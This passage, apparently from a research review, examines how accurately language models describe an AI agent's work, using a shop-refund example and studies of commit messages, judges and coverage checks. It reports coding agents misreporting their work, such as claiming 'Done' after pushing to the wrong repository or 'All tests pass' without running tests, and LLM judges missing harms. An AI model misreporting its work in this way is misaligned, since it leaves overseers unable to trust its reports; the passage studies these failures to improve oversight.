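A reader who doubts the apology can look for the email. An omitted change is harder to catch, because a reader who checks whether the agent renumbered eight clauses will find that it did and have no reason to look for a ninth change. The last error is especially likely here because the order row already contains the word "refunded".

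Some errors start before the model writes anything. If the selection step dropped the deleted clause, even a perfect model would have omitted it. Switching to a better model wouldn't fix this, so it helps to check the model's input before attributing the error to the model.

### Small models describing code changes

Programmers have been generating descriptions of changes for years. A commit is a set of code changes that a programmer saves together, and a commit message describes it in one or a few lines. Among tasks with known error rates, writing commit messages is one of the closest to describing an agent's changes.

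Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, had three small models write messages for 268 code changes. The models also wrote review comments, which point out problems in a change, for another 264. All three had been trained further on examples of the task. CCT5 has 220 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the other two have 7 and 8 billion. Two of the researchers labelled all 1,596 outputs, counting an output as a hallucination if it conflicted with the code, contradicted itself, merely copied its input, or did not do what the task required.

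| | CCT5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages with a hallucination | 19.5% | 21.6% | 14.2% |
| Commit messages that were informative and had no hallucination | 59.3% | 54.8% | 60.8% |
| Review comments with a hallucination | 47.0% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The remaining commit messages were either too generic to be useful or impossible to judge without knowing more about the project.

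Most of the hallucinations in commit messages conflicted with the code. One message described a fix for "protocol version 3" of a program, but the new code applied to versions below 3. A hurried reader would easily miss this error of scope. One review comment generated by CCT5 was a recommendation to replace the name `orderPathKey`, which appeared nowhere in the change.

Liu and colleagues suggest that review comments did worse because a reviewer has to go beyond what is directly visible in the change. If they are right, the same problem applies to the contract. A generated statement like "the supplier's liability is now uncapped", which resembles a review comment, is probably more likely to be wrong than "Clause 11 deleted", which resembles a commit message. However, the supplier needs the statement about liability.

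The percentages depend on the researchers' judgement as well as on the models. In a first trial round, the two researchers' agreement on the labels, corrected for chance, was only 0.36 for review comments and 0.30 for commit messages, where 1 is perfect. It came close to 1 only after a second round and discussion. Their categories also cover only errors in what a message contains, so a message that accurately described half of a change and left out the rest would not count as a hallucination.

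The results are weak evidence about current large models. Liu and colleagues tested models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, and the small models with extra training scored higher on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with a human-written one. But BLEU is a poor measure of accuracy. On review comments, CCT5 had the highest BLEU score of the three small models and also the highest rate of hallucination.

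### When a record looks wrong

Suppose the refund row contained 482000 instead of 4820. The manager would urgently need to know that the shop had requested a refund of $4,820.00 for a $48.20 kettle. But a model that has seen many kettle prices in training might write "$48.20" because that amount is more likely. If models did this regularly, their descriptions would be least reliable for unexpected changes, which readers most need to know about.

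Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested for this habit with nine open-weight models, which anyone can download. They collected 1,023 sets of facts about Czech and Slovak topics, each written as one to nine triples of subject, relation and object, much like the log entries in WATSON. For most sets, they also made a false version with other real names, places or dates, and a fictional version with made-up ones. Each model then put the triples into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. Another model, Kimi K3, rated how faithful each output was to its triples from 1 to 5.

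The habit was weak. On average, the outputs scored 4.49 for true facts and 4.44 for false ones, a difference of about 0.05. The two largest models, with 120 and 122 billion parameters, scored 4.94 and 4.92.

The average difference can be small even when a few outputs contain serious errors. If the whole difference came from outputs whose scores fell from 5 to 1, they would make up about one output in 80. In one such error, Llama 4 Scout dated the Battle of White Mountain to 1620, although the researchers had changed the date from 1620 to 2013 and the model's instructions were to keep every value exactly as given. The same model rejected 1848 as an album's release date because the singer had not been born yet. Telling the models to treat the data as authoritative barely changed the scores.

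The penalty for false facts depended on the rater, rising to 0.177 when DeepSeek V4 Pro rated the outputs instead of Kimi K3. Kimi K3's ratings agreed better with people's, but they were higher by 0.35 points for true facts and 0.16 for false ones. That 0.19-point difference is several times the penalty under Kimi K3's ratings, so Kochelka and colleagues don't think the penalty can be cleanly separated from the rater's bias.

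This is fairly encouraging for the refund example, but the evidence is indirect. The study tested conflicts between the data and facts from the models' training. In the shop, the conflicting information would probably be in the same prompt, such as the manager's request to refund a $48.20 kettle beside a row that contains 482000. The study did not test that kind of conflict.

Model size affected scores more than whether the facts were true. In English, the small models averaged 4.70 and the large ones 4.97. In Upper Sorbian, the small models averaged only 1.43, while the large ones averaged 4.85. For the large models, no category of error, such as a missing fact or an unsupported addition, affected more than 1.3% of outputs. But the inputs were short and clean, and somebody had already selected the facts and named every relation. Even so, faithfulness generally fell as the number of triples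 grew.

### Reading an attack into ordinary activity

Audit logs are much less tidy, and the model also has to interpret the activity they record. For *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built a test called AuditBench from 51 recordings of Linux and Windows machines, some with simulated attacks and some with only harmless work. They cut the recordings into pieces, usually 400 lines long, and gave each piece to the model separately.

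They tested five models from 2025. In one task, the models had to decide whether a piece of log contained an attack. These are the results on recordings from a large public collection:

| Model | Attacks found | Harmless pieces labelled as attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 (8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 (8%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 5 | 24 of 145 (17%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 115 of 145 (79%) |
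| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 116 of 145 (80%) |

A model that called everything an attack would also have found all five, so finding them all is less impressive than it looks. Results on one set of logs also don't reliably predict results on another. In the same task on the researchers' own recordings, Llama 4 Maverick made no mistakes when it read the logs in a shortened form, but it missed one of three attacks when it read the original logs. In a different task, the models had to find connections through which an attacker could take control of another machine, and they often missed them. In the public collection, the best model found 7 of 19, and GPT-5 found one.

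When the models correctly identified an attack, their explanations usually captured the main actions without adding false details. The false alarms mostly came from unusual names and high volumes of activity, and in these cases the models mistook real actions for signs of an attack. The prompts asked specifically about attacks, which may have encouraged this, so the rates don't carry over directly to a neutral request to describe what changed.

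The form of the records also affected accuracy. Anand and colleagues converted their own recordings into the edges of a provenance graph, which shortened one of them from 1,229,728 lines to 5,198. They compared the two forms on recordings that included five cases of an attacker setting up lasting access to a machine. GPT-5 mini found four of the five from the graph edges and two from the original recordings. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all five from the original recordings with no false alarms, but from the graph edges it found only four and raised eight false alarms. A company that switches models may therefore have to retest how it prepares the records.

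Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Normal, Track the Attack*, found similar inventions in OCR-APT's published reports. On one set of machines, the reports labelled ordinary monitoring commands such as `vmstat` and `lsof` as "reconnaissance", an attacker's first look around. They treated a routine script, `411.pkg-backup`, as evidence that an attacker had gained extra privileges and lasting access. The reports also misplaced much of the real evidence, assigning only 3 of 16 known signs of the attack to the correct stage in one dataset and 3 of 7 in another.

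Aly and colleagues report an average F1 score of 0.96 for OCR-APT, but that score measures how well it detects unusual activity, not how accurate its prose is. They also say its reports cover most stages of an attack. This finding and the low counts can both be true, because a report can mention most of the stages and put the wrong evidence under them. However, the low counts come from researchers who were presenting a competing system.

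That system, ANCHOR, gives the model two kinds of context. The first is a record of what normally happens on the machines being investigated, together with general knowledge about risky behaviour. The second is notes on the investigation so far, which the model can consult when it reads the next piece of evidence. Only high-confidence findings enter the notes, so that an early guess doesn't influence everything after it.

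Across six datasets, ANCHOR recovered more signs of the attacks and placed them in the correct stage more often than earlier systems. It still did better when it used the same language model as OCR-APT, so the improvement didn't come from a stronger model. The record of normal activity contributed the most, and the notes added a smaller gain.

The shop could provide similar context. If the model knows that a nightly job updates a timestamp on every open order, it won't report that somebody edited four thousand orders at 2 a.m. But ANCHOR's record of normal activity is only useful if that activity was harmless, which Zheng and colleagues assume. If the refund tool had always used the test account's key, the record would make that use look fine.

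### Written definitions

Definitions of the data are another kind of context. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, tested their value with Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all newer than the models in AuditBench. Each model wrote queries to answer 100 questions about a retailer's database, once with only the database's schema and once with an additional four-kilobyte document written by hand. The document explained how to calculate the usual business figures, how the database encodes data, and how to interpret ambiguous words. For example, such a document might specify that "inventory" means the latest daily count, not the sum of all daily counts.

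The three models answered between 45.5% and 50.5% of the questions correctly without the document, and between 67.7% and 68.7% with it. The differences between the models were not statistically significant in either case, so writing the definitions down mattered more than which of these models was used.

Both researchers work for Cube, which makes software for managing such definitions, so they have an interest in this result. But they also cite a test by others on drug-safety data from Bayer, where a similar document raised the share of correct queries from 8.3% to 78.3% for GPT-4, a much older model. In that test, cutting the schema down to the relevant parts without adding definitions still left half of the queries wrong.

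A model describing changes already has the changed rows, so it doesn't have to find the right table, as a model answering a question does. It still has to interpret those rows, and a written definition of "pending" in its prompt would make the claim "the customer has received $48.20" much harder to justify.

The models' answers still need checking when definitions are provided, because the models got nearly a third wrong even with the document. A query with the wrong meaning usually runs without an error message and returns a number that looks like a correct one.

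### The same evidence in a different order

Unlike a log, a state diff has no natural order. A program can list the orders table before or after the refunds table, and although the choice adds no information about what happened, it may still affect a language model's description of the changes.

Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, tested seven language models as judges of proposed actions. Each judge read the evidence about an action and decided whether to allow it, block it or ask the user. The researchers then presented the same evidence in a different order. Six of the seven judges changed their decision on between 17% and 91% of 98 proposed actions. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most stable judge, changed its decision on 7%. For the three most stable judges, every change was between allowing and blocking.

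These judges returned decisions rather than prose. In a description, a different order might change only the wording, but it could also change the meaning. The orders table has "partially_refunded" and the refunds table has "pending", so a model has to decide whether to call the refund done. If it gives extra weight to the first record it reads, it might write "refunded" with one order of the tables and "requested a refund" with the other. The studies above didn't test this, but it would be easy to test by shuffling the rows and comparing the descriptions.

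Running the same prompt twice would not reveal the problem. In another part of their study, Bounite and Iklassov tested whether attacks on agents succeeded. Repeated runs gave identical results when they used the same random seed, which set the order of the agent's tools, but changing the seed changed up to 17% of an agent's results. Always using the same sorting rule makes a description repeatable, but the choice of rule can still affect the result. For some agents, sorting the list of tools forwards instead of backwards raised the attacks' success rate by up to 19 percentage points.

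### How errors add up

Most of these figures are for a single short text or a single decision. The description of a long task contains many claims, and one wrong claim may be enough to mislead the reader. Suppose each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent. A description with 30 claims then contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − 0.02)³⁰ = 1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.545 ≈ 0.45

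so about 45% of such descriptions would be wrong somewhere. A description of the kettle refund with five claims would contain an error about 10% of the time. To keep the figure for 30 claims below 5%, the error rate per claim would have to be under 0.17%, or roughly one in 600.

The 2% is an assumption, because none of the studies above measured errors per claim in a model's description of an agent's state diff. The small models that wrote commit messages did much worse, hallucinating in 14% to 22% of very short texts. The large models in the study of false facts may have had an error rate of about 2% or lower, but their input was far easier than an agent's records.

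Errors are also unlikely to be independent. A model that misreads cents as dollars will probably do so in every sentence about money. If errors always came together, 2% of the 30-claim descriptions would be entirely wrong and the rest would have no errors. If each error fell in a different description, 60% of descriptions would contain one. The manager would probably notice thirty refunds that are each a hundred times too large, but she is less likely to notice a single wrong order number among thirty correct ones.

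Making fewer claims lowers the chance of a wrong one, but partly by leaving things out. The calculation counts errors but not omissions. "The agent processed a refund" contains almost nothing that could be wrong, so it would score better than a full account that got one detail wrong, even though the manager would learn much less from it.

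## Does a language model bring back the errors of self-report?

The describing model and the agent it describes are both language models. If the manager distrusts the agent's "I've refunded the kettle", she has some reason to distrust another model's sentence about the same refund. How strong that reason is depends on which causes of errors in self-reports would also affect a model that reads only change records.

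### Claims the records don't support

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly selected sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions between developers and coding agents. They took one report from each session and compared its claims with the messages and tool calls that came before it. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that contradicted the records or went beyond what they supported, and 57 contained three or more such claims.

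The researchers present this as a description of their sample, not an estimate for coding agents in general. The developers had all agreed to publish logs of their work on public projects, and agents used inside companies may do different work under different rules.

To see what kinds of error occur, Yang and colleagues studied a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported:

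| Kind of error | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", after the agent had pushed its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | 14 open to-do items, when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | A possible cause of silent audio, presented as the established cause |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", when the healthy version was the old one |

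Some claims count under two headings. The set is also biased towards errors that users notice, and users usually notice a fix that doesn't work sooner than a wrong explanation of the original fault.

Most of these agents had done real work. The one that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests before it pushed the result to the wrong place. Another raised a search's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The web page still requested 100 results each time, so the new default had no effect there. Resolving a challenged claim took 4.3 more user turns on average.

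### What reports leave out

A report can contain no false claims and still leave its reader badly informed. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared reports with logs in 5,115 sessions from the same collection and found that a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions on average. Much of this omission is harmless, since the median session had 59 actions and readers don't need to know about every file the agent opened. A better test of a report is whether its reader can answer questions about the work.

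Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, ran such a test, called CTXGAP. Agents worked on 37 real software problems, and at four points in each task a language model extracted facts about the state of the work and turned them into questions. The questions concerned such things as failed attempts, remaining risks and decisions. Another model then answered the same 4,799 questions from different material:

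| What the reading model received | Score |
|---|---|
| The user's instructions and the agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything the terminal had displayed | 73.6% |
| The full execution context, including tool results and the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

The agents themselves scored 93.6% when the researchers asked them the questions. They had the information, but much of it hadn't reached their reports. One agent working on Django, a program for building websites, noticed that a password change could cause a server error for a user logged in on a second device, but its reports did not convey this.

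The gap also appears when the agent succeeds. At the end of the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the problem, the reports supported a score of only 57.1%, compared with 91.9% for the full context.

These scores overstate what an ordinary reader would miss, because the questions cover details that many supervisors wouldn't ask about. But in a smaller sample, two language models picked the questions that mattered for supervision, and a gap of about 36 percentage points remained on the ones both picked. CTXGAP also used language models rather than people as readers. The full execution context isn't a system record, because it includes what the agent wrote to itself.

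When people classified a sample of the missing facts, the largest group was facts that the report mentioned without enough detail to answer the question. For 99 such facts, Xu and colleagues added one more mention to the report, and the score didn't improve. When they added evidence from the execution record instead, the score rose by 19 percentage points. They chose that evidence knowing the correct answers, so an agent or a describing model would probably gain less. For the kettle, adding such evidence would mean replacing "processed the refund" with "created refund 5512 for $48.20, which the provider has not confirmed".

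Summaries can leave out information and add information that wasn't in the original. When a long task produces more text than the model can handle, the agent's software has the model write a handoff summary, deletes most of the earlier history, and has the agent continue from the summary. The agent's final report may therefore be based partly on a summary rather than on the events themselves.

*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) looked for permissions and restrictions in such summaries that the record didn't support. On new examples, two small open-weight models invented or overextended a restriction in 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries, and stated a nonexistent permission in 0.1% and 1.3%. In one case, a person approved a change and then withdrew the approval, but the summary still listed it as given. The true rates may be higher, because the reviewing models read only the summaries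 that a set of rules had flagged.

These rates are low compared with the 37% for work reports, but they cover one narrow kind of statement in artificial tasks. Chu also cites OpenAI's finding that instructions to hide failures or invent missing data appeared in 2.15% of the summaries one of its models wrote during training, and in 0.27% of those another model wrote.

### How well descriptions match code

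A pull request is a proposal to change a project's code, with a description for reviewers. Because it contains both the description and the changes, researchers can compare the two across many pull requests.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 pull requests from five agents. Their score combines three rough signals: whether the length of the description suits the size of the change, whether the agent changed the types of file it mentions, and whether the wording suits the type of task. The score marked only 1.7% of the descriptions as seriously inconsistent, but it caught only 54.8% of the clear mismatches that people found when they labelled 600 pull requests by hand.

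The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly inconsistent descriptions by their main problem. Of these, 45.4% described a change that the code didn't contain, and 22.0% left out a significant change.

Two other studies compared agents with people and reached different results. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, found that agents' descriptions were slightly more similar to the code than people's on all four of their measures. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents did better on messages for single commits (median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68), but people did better on descriptions of the whole request (0.88 against 0.86).

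Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in method. Pham and Ghaleb compared the description of a whole request with its commit messages, while Ogenrwot and Businge compared it with the code and studied only accepted requests. In Gong and colleagues' data, projects accepted 28.3% of the requests with seriously inconsistent descriptions and 80.0% of the rest, so a study of accepted requests leaves out many of the worst descriptions.

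Neither comparison measured whether the descriptions were true. "Refunded $48.20 on order 7741" and "Refunded $84.20 on order 7741" would score as almost identical. This helps explain why 1.7% of descriptions looked seriously wrong in one study while 37% of reports contained an unfaithful claim in another. Yang and colleagues checked individual claims against the record. Work reports also cover tests, deployments and results that a pull request's code doesn't show.

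### Errors that come from the agent's position

An agent writes its report from its instructions, its plans, and the tool results it received, and it may never check the end state. The agent that pushed to the wrong repository had received a message that the push succeeded, but hadn't checked whether the changes appeared in the pull request. A describing model with a record of the pull request would have found that it still contained the old version. A diff of the shop's database would show a refund on order 7714 even if the agent believed it had chosen 7741.

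Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, tested how much the end state adds. They used language models as judges, which read evidence about a task and decide whether the agent caused harm. One judge read the trajectory, the record of the agent's instructions, tool calls and closing message. The other had tools for inspecting the files, websites and settings that the agent left behind, but could not see the trajectory. Both used the same underlying model and the same definition of harm. For the 127 harms on which both judges gave a verdict, the results were:

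| | State judge caught it | State judge missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory judge caught it | 66 | 10 |
| Trajectory judge missed it | 33 | 18 |

In one of the 33 harms that only the state judge caught, an agent saved a decoy payment card in place of the user's own, which appeared in the trajectory as an ordinary write. In eight of the ten harms that only the trajectory judge caught, the agent went along with a harmful instruction but changed nothing, so the state judge had nothing to detect.

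The state judge's advantage varied a lot by task. In browser tasks, it caught 95% of harms and the trajectory judge caught 23%. In desktop tasks, the trajectory judge caught slightly more, 67% against 64%, though people had labelled those tasks by reading trajectories, which may have favoured the trajectory judge. The state judge also raised false alarms on 14 of 86 harmless desktop runs, compared with 6 for the trajectory judge. These results are good evidence that an end state can contain things missing from the agent's account, but only indirect evidence about the accuracy of a description written from the end state, because the judges gave verdicts only on harm.

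Reading the end state would help less with claims about how something behaves. A file comparison shows that the default search limit went from 100 to 20,000. A describing model could easily write "searches now return up to 20,000 results", repeating the agent's mistake even though the record is accurate. More than a third of the claims in the set of 339 were of this general kind. An agent promised behaviour in circumstances that the code didn't handle, or inferred from a partial test that something worked. A describing model can avoid such errors by describing only the edit, but then the user doesn't learn whether the search works.

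An agent's report may also describe what it planned rather than what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of action types, such as reading or running commands, and measured whether the report fitted the plan or the log better. When an agent followed its plan, its report tended to fit the log. The further the agent had departed from its plan, the more the report resembled the plan (a rank correlation of 0.55). The measure is coarse, because a typical report contained only four claims, and the researchers couldn't tell whether this pattern comes from training or from the way models summarise.

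A model that describes the changes without being given the plan can't drift towards it. But it may still be given the manager's request, and with "refund the kettle" in its input, it could mistake a pending row for a completed refund. Removing the request would prevent this error, but the model could then only describe the change, not assess whether the agent had done what the manager wanted.

### What the model is asked

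The experiment in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) separates the effect of a judge's evidence from the effect of its instructions. At a simulated support desk that handles refunds, a script carries out each case correctly, and another program then inserts one error, such as refunding without the required eligibility check or refunding the wrong amount. Four of the six types of error leave the closing reply to the customer unchanged.

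Because every faulty run has a correct twin, Mohammadi could measure

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct twins flagged

A judge that flags runs at random gets a Δ of about zero, however many errors it appears to catch. A 14-billion-parameter model given only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of hidden errors, depending on which of the four types they were. But it flagged the correct twins equally often, so it wasn't detecting the errors.

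Mohammadi then varied the evidence and the instructions separately. For the errors that left the reply unchanged, Δ came out as follows:

| | Asked to judge the reply | Asked to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the request and the reply | 0 | About 0 |
| Sees every step | +0.69 | +1.00 |

No instruction helped without the steps, and even with them, what the model found depended on the instruction. When asked about the reply, the model found every refund that had skipped the check or used the wrong amount, but only 6 of 50 cases in which the agent had looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy.

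If this also holds for models that describe changes, the shop should ask the model to describe every change in the diff before asking whether the refund went through. A model asked only about the refund could easily overlook a deleted customer account. The experiment used one small model and one artificial support desk, so it is uncertain whether the result carries over.

### Errors that any writer can make

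A description has to be shorter than its records, whoever writes it. Xu and colleagues rewrote the agents' reports from the full execution context, kept the total length the same, and asked the same questions. The score rose by about eight percentage points, which is small beside the gap of about 41 points between the original reports and the full context. Reports could be better at their present length, but that length seems to account for much of what they leave out.

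A describing model would also have to choose what to leave out. One advantage is that the people who set it up can decide what it must always include, such as every deletion. But if it works through a long log in pieces and keeps notes, those notes can contain the same kinds of errors as handoff summaries. Chu found that changing the instructions can reduce such errors. In the development tasks, most of the invented restrictions followed the agent's earlier reasoning that some ordinary action needed approval. When Chu replaced the sentence "Some actions need approval." with one explaining where requirements come from, the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% in new tasks.

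A second possible cause is training that rewards a model for sounding as if it has finished the task. Yang and colleagues discuss the suggestion that current rewards favour working code and replies that present the task as complete, because the accuracy of a report is harder to score. They cite an experiment in which a model learning to predict tool results began to insert assurances of success. Its scores from a judge went up, but its predictions didn't become more accurate. This explanation for the overstated success in real reports is still a hypothesis.

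If the hypothesis is right, using a separate model would help only in part. The describing model has no work of its own to present as finished. But its developers probably trained it in much the same way as the agent, and it may even be the same product, so it would share the agent's general preference for tidy endings. Later training could also reintroduce the preference. If the shop's managers rated descriptions and the developers trained the model on those ratings, "refund complete" might well please more managers than "the provider has not confirmed the refund".

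### The agent's own words among the inputs

An agent's error enters a description most directly when the describing model reads it. A designer may have good reason to include the agent's messages, because they help explain why a change happened. AgentSight, for example, combines system events with the agent's exchanges with its own language model, and a describing model then reads both. If the agent wrote that it had refunded the whole order, that claim is part of the describing model's evidence.

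The 14-billion-parameter judge in Mohammadi's experiment often missed conflicts between the closing reply and the records, even though it had the records. One type of inserted error added an invented promise to the reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although nothing in the run mentioned a subscription. The judge went through every step, found the procedure correct, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. Over 50 runs with an invented promise, it caught one wording all eight times and the other three wordings once in 42 attempts.

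Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a related problem with their own method. They had a language model check claims from self-reports against the actions in the log, then had a person judge 99 of the same claims without seeing the model's verdicts. The model accepted 67% of them and the person 36%. The model accepted 37 claims that the person rejected, and rejected only 7 that the person accepted. One of the claims the person rejected was "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had searched through test files but never run them.

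This is weak evidence about a model that reads only records, because the checking model had read the agent's claims. It also belonged to the same family as the models used in most of the sessions, so its leniency could have come from the wording of the claims, similar training, or a looser standard for what counts as support.

Giving a model the agent's account may also make it check the end state less carefully. Setia and colleagues tested a third judge, which had both the trajectory and the tools for inspecting the end state. On 150 desktop runs, it made an average of 12.6 tool calls, compared with 24.1 for the state judge, which had only the tools. The effect on accuracy is less clear. The judge with both sources caught 42 of 61 harms in those runs and the state judge caught 39, but in one browser task the judge with both sources passed a run in which the state judge had found the harm.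 They also saw signs that text presenting an action as authorised makes a trajectory judge more lenient, though their sample was too small to confirm it.

Change records contain the agent's own words even when its messages are left out, because the agent also chooses file names, writes commit messages and fills in database fields. If a describing model reads the reason in the refund event and writes "the kettle arrived broken", it repeats the agent's claim as fact, even though it read only change records. Anyone else who can add text to those records could also use it to mislead the describing model.

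The shop can limit this by labelling each field with its source, so the model can write "the agent gave the reason as 'arrived broken'". Labelling works less well for a contract or a program, where the text the agent wrote is the change itself.

### When two models make the same mistake

If the manager reads both the self-report and a description from a separate model, and looks into every disagreement, she will miss only the errors that both texts share. The number of shared errors depends on the two error rates and on how strongly the errors are correlated.

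Let p be the chance that a claim in the self-report is wrong, q the chance that the description is wrong on the same point, and r the correlation between the two errors. The chance that both are wrong is

pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, independent errors (r = 0) coincide 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is

0.02 + 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 8%

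The value of p is realistic for coding agents, because the accuracy figures for FaithDetector, Yang and colleagues' checking program, imply that about one in five of the 2,356 claims in its test was unfaithful. The value of q is only an assumption.

For 1,000 claims, the two cases look like this:

| | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 20 | 80 |
| Only the self-report wrong | 180 | 120 |
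| Only the description wrong | 80 | 20 |
| Both right | 720 | 780 |

The describing model makes 100 wrong claims out of 1,000 in both columns. In the first column, where its errors are independent of the agent's, the manager's comparison exposes 180 of the agent's 200 errors. In the second, where the correlation is 0.5, it exposes only 120. Agreement between the two texts is also weaker evidence of accuracy in the second column. If the texts contain the same mistake whenever both are wrong, 20 of the 740 points they agree on are false in the first column (2.7%), compared with 80 of 860 in the second (9.3%). The manager would find fewer disagreements in the second case and might take that as a good sign.

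The counts from Setia and colleagues allow an estimate of how strongly misses correlate when one model works from two kinds of evidence. Of 61 harms in the desktop tasks, the trajectory judge missed 20 and the state judge missed 22. If the misses were independent, the judges would have had about 7 in common. They had 14, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49. In the file-system and browser tasks, the correlations were only about 0.22 and 0.12, but these figures are very uncertain because the state judge missed so few harms there.

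Shared training is only one possible explanation for the overlap in the judges' failures. Some harms leave little evidence of any kind, so any judge would tend to miss them. In the desktop tasks, the trajectory judge also received a caption of the final screen, so the two judges' evidence overlapped a little. The figure of 0.49 therefore measures how much their failures overlapped, without isolating the model's contribution.

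Asking the same model several times doesn't make its errors independent either. Mohammadi ran the step-checking judge three times on each case and took the majority verdict. For the invented promises, the majority verdict missed 42 of 50, and all three runs missed 32 of those. Each run missed most of these errors, so a good part of this overlap would be expected by chance. But the vote tripled the cost and brought no measurable gain.

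These results come from comparing single models with themselves, so they can't show how much the shop would gain by using a describing model from a different developer than its agent's. Models from different developers are trained on much of the same public text, and two of them might both misread "partially_refunded" as meaning that the customer has the money. A fixed rule that reads the state column would make that mistake only if its author did.

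### Does a describing model solve the problem or move it?

A sceptic could say that the manager has gained very little, because she has only swapped one language model's prose for another's. The second model has to shorten its material, may have the same habits from training, and did not observe the work. It may have no record that the agent tried the refund twice, or that the first attempt failed without changing anything. The evidence supports the sceptic on omissions and on claims about whether something works, which both remain problems when a different model does the writing.

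The argument for a separate model is that it works from different inputs, which matters more than having a different writer. If the agent believes it refunded the kettle but the diff contains a refund for the wrong order, that belief can't affect a description written by a model that never receives it. This argument is strongest for claims about recorded state, such as which order the agent changed, how many files it created, or whether a row exists. Self-reports often get these facts wrong, and the errors can be serious. The 33 harms that only the state judge caught support this argument if the describing model reads only records.

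Both positions can be right about different sentences in the same description. The change of inputs helps a great deal with "The shop's database contains a pending refund of $48.20 on order 7741", but hardly at all with "The customer's problem is solved".

None of the studies above compares an agent's self-report with a description of the same task that a separate model wrote only from change records. The rewritten reports in CTXGAP come closest, but their source included the agent's reasoning, and the test measured how many questions a reader could answer rather than how many sentences were false.

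A direct comparison would be fairly simple to set up. Thinkingbox, the benchmark of business cases with known end states, already has thousands of failed attempts that ended with a normal closing message. Researchers could give a describing model the state diff from each attempt and limit its description to the length of the agent's message. People would then mark every claim in both texts as right or wrong without knowing who wrote it. The researchers would also need to count the changes each text left out, because otherwise the vaguer text would score better. A third set of descriptions, from a model given both the diff and the agent's message, would show how many of the agent's errors the model repeats because it read the message.

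## How can a description be checked against the records beneath it?

A description of an agent's work must be sound and complete. It is sound if every claim in it is supported, meaning that the claim follows from the records it cites together with the stated definitions. It is complete if its coverage, the share of recorded changes that it either explains or lists as unexplained, is 100%. The claim "A refund of $48.20 on order 7741 is pending" can be supported even if the description containing it is incomplete because it omits a deleted customer account.

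### Fourteen changed rows

Suppose the manager gives the agent three jobs: refund the kettle, refund a $31.50 lamp on order 7752, and close three support tickets about late deliveries. The state diff afterwards contains 14 changed rows. A describing model writes three sentences and lists the rows that each one accounts for:

| Sentence | Rows it accounts for | Number |
|---|---|---|
| "A refund of $48.20 on order 7741 is pending." | One refund, two ledger entries, one order | 4 |
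| "A refund of $31.50 on order 7752 is pending." | One refund, two ledger entries, one order | 4 |
| "Three support tickets are closed." | Three tickets | 3 |

A program can now subtract the listed rows from the diff. If D is the set of changed rows and E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the rows behind the three sentences, then

unexplained = D ∖ (E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ E₃)

which leaves 14 − 11 = 3 rows. One holds the time of the agent's last login and another a running count of open tickets. The third is in the suppliers table, where the bank account number of the firm that makes the kettles has changed. The shop's next payment to that firm will go to the new account, whoever owns it.

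The subtraction revealed this without any information about what a bank account is. Checking the three sentences one by one would not have revealed it, because all three are true.

Coverage is 11/14, or about 79%. It rises to 100% when the program adds the remaining three rows to the description as unexplained. Any description can reach 100% this way, even a useless one that lists all 14 rows as unexplained, so the number of unexplained rows matters too.

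Counting changed values is safer than counting whole rows. If the agent had also changed the delivery address on order 7741, a count of rows would miss it, because the description's first sentence already accounts for that row.

A model can also cite rows that its sentence doesn't explain. "The agent updated the shop's records", citing all 14 rows, would score 100% for coverage. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, had language models write statements about tables and measured coverage in much the same way, as the share of rows that at least one statement referred to. The smallest model's statements covered 95% of the rows, but automated checks confirmed fewer than half of them as true.

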